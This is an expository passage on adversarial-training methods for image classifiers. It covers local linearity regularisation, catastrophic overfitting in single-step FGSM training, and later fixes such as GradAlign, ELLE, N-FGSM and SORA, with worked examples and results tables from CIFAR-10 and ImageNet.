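CURE compares the gradient of the loss at only two points, so it can miss curvature elsewhere in the allowed region. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) proposed the local linearity regulariser (LLR), which searches the whole region for the point where the loss differs most from a linear prediction. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, most of which goes into the steps of the inner maximisation. With too few steps, a network learns to make adversarial examples harder for the attack to find instead of becoming robust to them.

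### Measuring linearity

The loss and its gradient at an image x give a linear prediction of the loss at x + δ, namely L(x) + δ·∇L(x). The error of this prediction is

g(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

and the local linearity measure γ(ε, x) is the largest value of g(δ) over all δ within the limit ε. It is zero if the loss is exactly linear there. Together with the slope, γ limits how far the loss can move:

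|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x) for every allowed δ

The proof takes two lines.

1. Add and subtract the slope term: L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·∇L(x) + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)].
2. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the size of the bracket is g(δ), which is at most γ.

CURE's theorem needs a quadratic loss, but this bound holds for any differentiable one.

For a single input with loss 0.2 + 2δ + 10δ² and ε = 0.1, the slope at the original input is 2, so the slope term is at most 0.2. Subtracting the linear prediction leaves 10δ², so γ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The bound on the rise in loss is therefore 0.3, and the loss reaches it at δ = 0.1, rising from 0.2 to 0.5. At δ = −0.1, the slope lowers the loss by 0.2 but the curvature raises it by 0.1, so the loss falls by only 0.1.

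### Adversarial training with too few steps

Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured γ on the training images with a 50-step search. γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. With ten classes, a loss of 2.30 is enough to guarantee an error, so a linear prediction of the loss that is off by 10 is almost useless to an attacker. In plots, the loss surface around a test image was jagged after one-step training and much smoother after eight-step training.

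The middle column gives accuracy under their strongest attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Strongest attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

Nearly all the change in γ and robust accuracy came between two and four steps. Increasing the number of steps from four to sixteen added 0.23 points of robust accuracy.

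### The training objective

LLR adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one for each term of the bound:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is furthest off, and λ and μ are weights. Training runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and compute the loss and its gradient at each clean image.
2. Start δ at a random point in the allowed cube.
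3. Compute the gradient of g, which is the difference between the loss gradients at x + δ and at x, with its sign reversed if the loss is below the prediction.
4. Move δ in the direction that raises g, using the Adam optimiser, and project it back into the cube. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
5. Use the final δ to compute both penalties, add them to the loss on the clean images and update the weights.

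The random start is necessary because g and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. TRADES needs a little noise for the same reason.

The search in LLR takes about as much computation per step as PGD, but training cannot defeat it in the same way. In the earlier one-dimensional example, FGSM overshot the peak of the loss 0.55 + 0.8δ − δ² and ended at δ = 1, where the loss was only 0.35. Adversarial training would leave the peak in place because the loss at δ = 1 is already low. The linear prediction at δ = 1 is 1.35, so g is 1.0 there and LLR would penalise it heavily. Because g is an absolute difference, LLR penalises a loss below the linear prediction as much as one equally far above it.

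Qin and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet-28-8 with one or two inner-search steps. They set μ to zero for LLR, so only the γ term was active.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

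With two steps, LLR produced values of γ on test images similar to those from adversarial training with 20 steps. It matched the 44.54% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public network under the same attack and had about three points more clean accuracy. One step was not enough for either LLR or adversarial training.

### CIFAR-10 results by attack strength

Qin and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 models with 10 inner steps for the WideResNet-28-8 and 15 for the WideResNet-40-8, so these models are not evidence that the training takes little compute. They used softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), in place of ReLU because the bound needs a differentiable loss, and they raised ε gradually from 0 to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs.

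They tested every model with three attacks of increasing strength. The weakest is PGD-20. The second, an untargeted attack, takes 200 Adam steps from each of 20 random starts to raise the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. The third, a multi-targeted attack, does the same for each wrong class separately, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails.

| Network | Training | Activation | Clean | PGD-20 | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
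|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published models | Adversarial training | original | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| | CURE | original | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| WideResNet-28-8 | Adversarial training | softplus | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| | CURE | softplus | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| | TRADES | softplus | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| | LLR | softplus | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
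| WideResNet-40-8 | Adversarial training | ReLU | 85.58% | 56.32% | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| | TRADES | ReLU | 86.25% | 53.38% | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| | Adversarial training | softplus | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| | CURE | softplus | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| | TRADES | softplus | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| | LLR | softplus | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

On the larger softplus network, adversarial training scores slightly higher than LLR until the strongest attack, which lowers its accuracy from 55.26% to 49.79% and LLR's from 54.95% to 52.81%. Qin and colleagues suggested that some gradient masking may remain after adversarial training and that LLR avoids it by making the loss linear. TRADES fits that explanation less well, because it has no linearity penalty and lost only 1.1 points between the same two attacks. The published adversarially trained network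 lost 1.4.

In the re-test, CURE reached 45.43%, compared with 37.57% for the published model. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement in their baselines largely to a learning-rate schedule similar to the one in TRADES. CURE still trailed adversarial training on the same network by 3.4 points, so better settings explain much of its original shortfall but not all of it.

Softplus may also have helped, though not with every method. On the WideResNet-40-8, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 2.9 points for adversarial training and lowered it by 0.3 for TRADES. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a clearer benefit on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 on one-step attacks and tested it with PGD-200 at 4/255. A sharper form of softplus raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 38.7%, and SiLU raised it to 42.3%.

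To find out why smooth activations helped, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This added 1.5 points of robustness when used only for the attack, 2.8 when used only for the weight updates, and 3.9 when used for both. Smoother gradients therefore improved both the attack and the learning. On CIFAR-10, however, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU worked best, but smooth activations in general did not reliably increase robustness.

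### The agreement with AutoAttack

Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% accuracy on the published WideResNet-40-8, almost exactly the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues reported. The original attack used much more computation than AutoAttack. It made 180 runs of 200 steps on each image, with 20 random starts for each of nine wrong classes, while AutoAttack's targeted APGD makes nine runs of 100 steps. The agreement is good evidence that the original test was thorough and the robustness is real.

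The LLR model is weaker evidence that linearity makes an attack that takes little compute sufficient. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching APGD from an untargeted to a targeted loss lowered the LLR model's accuracy by 2.61 points, compared with 1.75 for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 0.94 for TRADES. APGD on the cross-entropy loss left the LLR model at 55.70%, nearly three points too high. LLR makes the cross-entropy easy to maximise, but the highest cross-entropy does not always produce a misclassification, and an attack aimed at one class can succeed where an untargeted one fails. Square Attack left accuracy higher, at 60.01%, so there was no sign of serious gradient masking.

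The results do not show whether LLR is better than TRADES. The published TRADES model had 52.58% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, 0.23 points below LLR. Under AutoAttack it had 53.08%, 0.24 points above LLR, but that test used an ε of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which made the attack very slightly weaker. The two are practically level, and RobustBench now ranks them 67th and 69th.

### ImageNet and the cost of training

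On ImageNet, LLR with two inner steps beat adversarial training with 30. All the networks below are based on ResNet-152. The denoising network adds blocks that filter its internal features, and it is also adversarially trained.

| Limit | Training | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| 4/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 69.70% | 38.90% |
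| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| 16/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 66.80% | 7.50% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% |

These figures come from 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy at 4/255 has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. LLR's 7.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 47.0% accuracy is probably an overestimate because Qin and colleagues did not run the multi-targeted attack on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, that attack could take days even on 50 graphics cards. Croce and Hein found that the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 32.0% to 27.7% when they replaced an untargeted attack with one aimed at nine classes.

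At 16/255, LLR was no longer more robust than the other two methods, and its clean accuracy was more than 12 points below that of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues doubted that this perturbation limit was reasonable for ImageNet, because the attacks visibly changed the images. In one image, the attack had removed the kerb beside a bobsleigh and added faint objects to the white background. That objection applies to all three methods, but it does not explain why LLR's clean accuracy was so much lower.

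Training the LLR network for 4/255 took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. LLR was only about five times faster despite using 15 times fewer inner steps, probably in part because training on a penalty that contains a gradient requires an extra backward pass. The speed-up also depends on using 30 steps for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, four steps had worked almost as well as 16, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later reached 56.12% under AutoAttack with three-step PGD training on ImageNet, though with a newer type of network.

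Smooth adversarial training soon overtook LLR on this dataset. Xie and colleagues reported 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, 9.5 and 11.6 points above LLR, though they used a different architecture, EfficientNet-L1. Later linearity penalties for one-step training dropped the iterative search. They include GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), and ELLE, which needs three forward passes according to *SORA* (2026).

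### The reviewers' objections

The three NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) were generally favourable, but the first reviewer suspected that the comparison with TRADES was unfair. The retrained TRADES models had 87% to 88% clean accuracy, while other papers usually reported 84% to 85%, which suggested that β had been chosen for clean accuracy rather than robustness. The reviewer was still sceptical after the researchers replied. The published TRADES model supports the suspicion. Its accuracy under attack, 52.58%, is about three points above one retrained softplus version and two above the other, though it uses a wider network.

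The second reviewer asked why anyone should minimise an upper bound on the change in loss when PGD training minimises the attacked loss directly. There would be little reason to if the inner search were perfect. With a two-step search, though, minimising the attacked loss gave 0% robust accuracy and minimising the bound gave 44.50%. The same reviewer asked for results on DeepFool, an attack that relies on linear approximations and so might do well against LLR. In the final paper's DeepFool results, LLR again came first among the softplus models, scoring 65.87% against 64.29% for adversarial training. This result adds little because DeepFool was much weaker than the other attacks.

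The third reviewer found the slope term illogical because an attacker can choose any direction, so a penalty should cover the steepest one, but LLR measures the slope only towards δ*. The objection is sound in theory. Suppose two inputs change by a and b, the loss is 0.2 + 2a + 10b², and ε = 0.1. The error in the linear prediction comes only from the b² term, so the search moves b to 0.1 or −0.1 and leaves a at its starting value. If that value is near zero, so is the slope penalty, even though an attacker could raise the loss by 0.2 by changing a.

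The gap may be small in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature were closely aligned after adversarial fine-tuning. When the two are aligned, δ* also points roughly along the gradient.

Removing the slope term reduced the WideResNet-28-8's accuracy under the strongest attack from 51.13% to 49.38%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. The term helped even in its imperfect form, and on ImageNet it accounted for most of the lead over adversarial training.

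### Linearity without a margin

Qin and colleagues argued that γ should nevertheless be enough in theory, because cross-entropy curves wherever it slopes. If a quadratic approximation is accurate, a small γ forces the slope term to be small too:

|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √(2γ / p(y))

For example, with p(y) = 80% and γ = 0.02, the slope term cannot exceed 0.22. A cruder limit requires no approximation. An image is safe if the loss is exactly linear and L(x) is below 0.35, or if the loss is only roughly linear and L(x) + γ is below 0.35.

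Both results depend on the clean image already having a low loss or a high p(y). A loss can be linear without meeting this condition, and a decision boundary can still lie close to an image that the network classifies with little confidence. The table illustrates this with three linear losses for two classes. δ is in units of ε and runs from −1 to 1, and the last column is the TRADES penalty before multiplication by β.

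| Loss | Clean loss | Worst loss | Prediction under attack | γ | Slope term | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 + 0.2δ | 0.3 | 0.5 | right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 + 0.3δ | 0.5 | 0.8 | wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

All three have a γ of zero, including the one that fails. An attack that follows its gradient finds the error in one step, so the test result would be accurate but poor. Linearity makes the gradient reliable, which makes a short inner search useful in training. Robustness also requires a low loss on the clean image and a gentle slope.

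TRADES instead penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. Its KL term is zero only for the constant loss in the first row, although the second loss has the same worst case and is lower on the clean image. For the second loss, the KL divergence is largest at δ = −1, where the network becomes more confident in the right answer. TRADES therefore penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones. LLR with γ alone would rank the second loss above the first. The slope term favours a constant loss, so the full LLR method lies between LLR with γ alone and TRADES. LLR also depends only on the probability of the correct class, while TRADES penalises changes in the probabilities of all the classes.

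In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared the methods by how much an attack could change a network's outputs relative to the size of the perturbation. They used their own version of LLR and a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | Relative change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| LLR | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.7 |
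| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

Networks with more constant outputs were more robust. This supports constancy over linearity, but less strongly than the table suggests. LLR's 22.05% is less than half the accuracy Qin and colleagues measured under harder attacks, so the new version must have differed from theirs in some important way. Its high clean accuracy suggests that its penalties were too weak.

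Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that successful attacks on a PGD-trained ResNet-18 changed its logits less, on average, than unsuccessful ones. They concluded that adversarial training had made the network too insensitive to perturbations of the images on which attacks succeeded, which left the decision boundary in the wrong place. A simpler possible explanation is that an image that starts near a boundary needs only a small change to cross it.

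Wang and Liu's remedy is to make the logits change linearly between the clean image and the attacked one. A quarter of the way along, for instance, the logits should have made a quarter of their total change. Wang and Liu reported gains in clean and robust accuracy over four common baselines.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested more directly whether every image needs the full perturbation. They picked out training images on which an attack could fool the model with a tenth of the usual ε. Reducing the perturbation on these images to that level, or to zero, barely affected robust accuracy, while doing the same to the remaining images reduced it considerably. The small perturbation also gave better clean accuracy. Their method keeps the small perturbation for these images, which lie near a decision boundary, and adds a penalty based on two randomly altered copies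 of each image. It attacks both copies, blends the results and trains the network's output on the blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. Both this method and Wang and Liu's add linearity to adversarial training, so their reported gains do not show that linearity alone would be enough.

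## From 2019: cheap single-step training and its sudden loss of robustness

LLR cut the inner search on ImageNet to two steps. Other researchers tried using only one. FGSM training needs two forward-backward passes per batch, compared with eight for PGD-7 and eleven for PGD-10.

Until 2019, FGSM training had failed to protect models against PGD. In two papers from 2019 and 2020, small changes to the procedure made it work, at least at the usual perturbation limit.

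### Free and Fast adversarial training

The backward pass used to update the weights can also produce the gradient with respect to the image, with almost no extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) is based on this.

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the batch with its current perturbation, and take the gradients for both the weights and the images.
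2. Move the perturbation by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to the limit.
3. Update the weights.
4. Repeat with the same batch, for example eight times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

With eight repeats per batch, Free training makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset, so it takes the same total computation as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast is better than free* that it still took more than 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet. They suspected that it worked mainly because each attack started from a non-zero perturbation. A perturbation left over from other images is unlikely to be a good starting point, so a random one should work as well.

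Fast adversarial training starts from a random perturbation within the 8/255 limit, takes one FGSM step of 10/255 and clips the result back to the limit. Half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls also shorten training. The CIFAR-10 results below all use these techniques and are measured against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
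| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the last batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

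A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes, compared with a reported 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of that difference came from the general speed-up techniques and a different network, which brought PGD-7 training down to 69 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM then made training about six times faster. Wong and colleagues said Fast training was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with Mądry and colleagues' original 45.8%, but PGD-7 with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust.

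On RobustBench, the published Free model has 41.47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the Fast model has 43.21%. Both are a little below the 44.04% of the original PGD-trained network.

### The collapse

The two rows with 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Both networks had some robustness earlier in training. Stopping early gave the first one 38.86% accuracy under PGD-50, though its clean accuracy was then only 71.14%.

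Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, slightly above the 85% clean accuracy typical of their FGSM-trained networks. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single step had been solving the inner maximisation well.

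The collapse takes less than an epoch. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a network whose accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32, a warning visible only at this fine scale. After the collapse, robust accuracy was 86% under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, so even a short iterative attack can miss the collapse completely.

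### How the loss bends

FGSM training measures the loss at only one distance from the clean image, not at the points in between. Two losses can be compared along this path, with δ running from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the FGSM image. Loss A is 0.3 + 0.3δ and loss B is 0.3 + 2δ − 2.1δ². In a two-class problem, the model is wrong when the loss is above 0.69.

| | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
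| Clean image | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| FGSM image | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Highest point between them | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Prediction at the highest point | right | wrong |

FGSM training favours B, because B's loss under FGSM is 0.20 and A's is 0.60. PGD training favours A, because a series of small steps finds the peak of B at δ = 0.48. Loss B also explains how accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy, because the attacked image has a lower loss than the original. Once the loss has this shape, FGSM no longer makes the images harder, so training on them is much like training on clean images.

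In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues found this pattern by attacking a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. When the steps were taken in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, since the network has learned to resist perturbations of one particular size.

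Other measurements suggest that the loss surface bends. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, the average cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added artificial features to CIFAR-10 and found that curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. On the original images, curvature also rose sharply when robustness collapsed.

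A very small network can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters and found that one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in a deep network.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse in robustness, but is not necessary.

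### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples pushed to the corners of the allowed cube, where FGSM examples lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety made no difference in this test.

They proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Each colour value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by α and stops if it reaches the limit. Its average squared change is

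ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε, this is 0.79ε², so the typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear. For α = 2ε, the formula gives exactly ε², the same as for plain FGSM. Random-start training collapsed at this step size in the table above.

When both used early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD-50, almost matching Fast training's 45.60%. But shortening the step only delays the loss of robustness to larger ε. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and Fast training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 Fast training collapsed to 0%.

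### Why training does not recover

The bent loss explains why FGSM fails to find adversarial examples, but not why further training leaves the network in that state. Pan averaged the weights over recent training steps, which gave a network that was still robust, and interpolated linearly from those weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to push the weights back.

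Two other papers describe what the network learns instead. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes. Both accounts are compatible with the bent loss, since a network that recognises one perturbation would have a low loss there, but not necessarily between that point and the original input.

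### Penalties on changes in the gradient

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to FGSM training:

λ[1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))], where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here η is a random perturbation within the limit. Gradients of (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and give a penalty of λ. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network can't reduce it just by shrinking them.

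The table gives accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, without early stopping. It includes FGSM training combined with a penalty on the squared gradient and with the curvature penalty from CURE.

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Fast | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
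| FGSM with CURE penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits, and even at 32/255. But it needs double backpropagation and takes about three times as long as FGSM training. PGD-2 needs only one more forward and backward pass than FGSM and was at least as accurate at 8/255. GradAlign was worth the extra training time only at the larger limit, where some PGD-2 runs also collapsed.

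Under AutoAttack at 8/255, GradAlign's accuracy was 44.54%, compared with 42.80% for Fast training. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy was 20.56%, more than eight points below its accuracy under PGD, so PGD results at large perturbation limits need particular caution.

On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even without a penalty. At 6/255, Fast training collapsed to 0.1% but plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. These were single runs, so the difference may not be typical.

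Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, penalised curvature in the direction of the attack. They minimised

L(x + εs) + λ‖∇L(x + εs) − ∇L(x)‖, where s is the sign of ∇L(x)

The second term is close to the CURE penalty, but it spans the full distance to the FGSM image. The first term trains on that image. If the gradient is the same at both ends, FGSM and PGD are likely to move in nearly the same direction. In the paper's FGSM runs without the penalty, accuracy under PGD fell just as the curvature surged.

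Huang and colleagues' method took 106 minutes to train a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, against 214 for PGD-20 training. But few people train with 20 steps, and PGD-7 training would be faster than their method, at about 82 minutes, if time is proportional to the number of passes. They reported higher robust accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10, measured with PGD, DeepFool and other attacks but not AutoAttack.

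### Penalties that use only the loss

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) introduces SEAT, a single-step training method that penalises a linearity error similar to LLR's. FGSM relies on a linear approximation in which the loss rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, regardless of the loss's curvature. The paper identifies this fixed magnitude as the main cause of the collapse and combines its penalty with a scaled step size. Li, Yu and colleagues published a journal version, *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization*, in 2024.

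*Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELLE, a method that tests linearity without using a gradient. ELLE adds the following steps to FGSM training.

1. Draw two random points a and b within the limit around the image.
2. Pick a random point c on the line between them, a fraction t of the way from a to b.
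3. Compute the loss at all three points.
4. Add λ[L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b)]² to the training loss.

If the loss is linear, its value at c equals the weighted average of its values at a and b, so the penalty is zero. Take the earlier loss 0.2 + 2δ + 10δ², with a at −0.1, b at 0.1 and c halfway between. The losses at a and b are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, but the loss at c is 0.2. Curvature causes this gap of 0.1. For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately t(1 − t)/2 times the second derivative with respect to t along the line from a to b.

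ELLE needs three extra forward passes and more memory, but no double backpropagation. A 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for plain FGSM training and 15.9 for GradAlign. The variant ELLE-A usually keeps the penalty weight λ low. It raises λ to its maximum when the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, then lets λ decay.

The following accuracies were measured under AutoAttack. The LLR penalty here is a simplified version that uses one random point instead of the inner search.

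| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% |

ELLE-A was about as robust as GradAlign and took 40% as long to train, but PGD-10 training was 2.6 points better at 8/255 and 6.7 points better at 16/255. The GradAlign figure at 16/255 may be too low, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 20.56% and Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trouble tuning the method at that limit.

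Later runs by other researchers cast doubt on ELLE's stability. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained it three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and reported an average accuracy of 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. These figures would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Average accuracy under PGD-50 was 47.19%, so PGD-50 did not detect most of the failure.

### More noise, and a step size that adapts

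De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method, N-FGSM, in *Make Some Noise*. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each colour value, takes an FGSM step from there and does not clip the result back to the limit. It needs no penalty or extra passes. The noise typically changes a value by 1.15ε, which is more than an FGSM step does, so randomness can't prevent the collapse only by shortening the perturbation.

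N-FGSM does well when its training stays stable. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it had 20.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, more than any of the penalties in the table above. But it could still collapse at larger perturbation limits or in longer training. With a 200-epoch schedule, it collapsed from 18/255 upwards on CIFAR-10 and from 8/255 on house numbers. A WideResNet trained with N-FGSM at 26/255 ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-20, while one trained with ELLE kept 14.25%. Combining N-FGSM with ELLE avoided the collapse in every CIFAR-10 and house-number test.

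SORA, from 2026, also uses unclipped noise, but adjusts the size of the step to the curvature of the loss. It relies on a measure called PertAlign:

cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + δ))

Here x′ is the image after a random start and δ is the single-step perturbation. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack. It gets the second by extending the backward pass of the weight update to the input, as Free training does, so the measure adds almost no computation. PertAlign compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step, whereas GradAlign uses the image and a random point. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

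The step size comes from a quadratic approximation. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign and H the Hessian. Along p, the loss changes by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α² p·Hp

If the loss curves downwards, this is highest at α = −‖g‖₁/(p·Hp). There is no need to compute H. After a trial step of size α₀, the gradient is g′ = g + α₀Hp, and substituting this gives

α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

The earlier loss 0.55 + 0.8δ − δ² has a slope of 0.8 at the original input and 0.4 after a trial step of 0.2. The formula gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, exactly where the loss peaks.

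In practice, SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02, replaces the ratio with a running average over earlier batches and caps α* at 2ε. Each colour value then gets its own step size, drawn at random between 0 and α*. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so SORA acted mostly as a noise method there. SORA adjusted α* throughout training on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which other fast methods often collapse.

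Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on six datasets and four types of network, and reported that SORA matched or beat the other fast methods in every case. The table shows two of the harder cases at ε = 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and AAER is an earlier method that penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the originals.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
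|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
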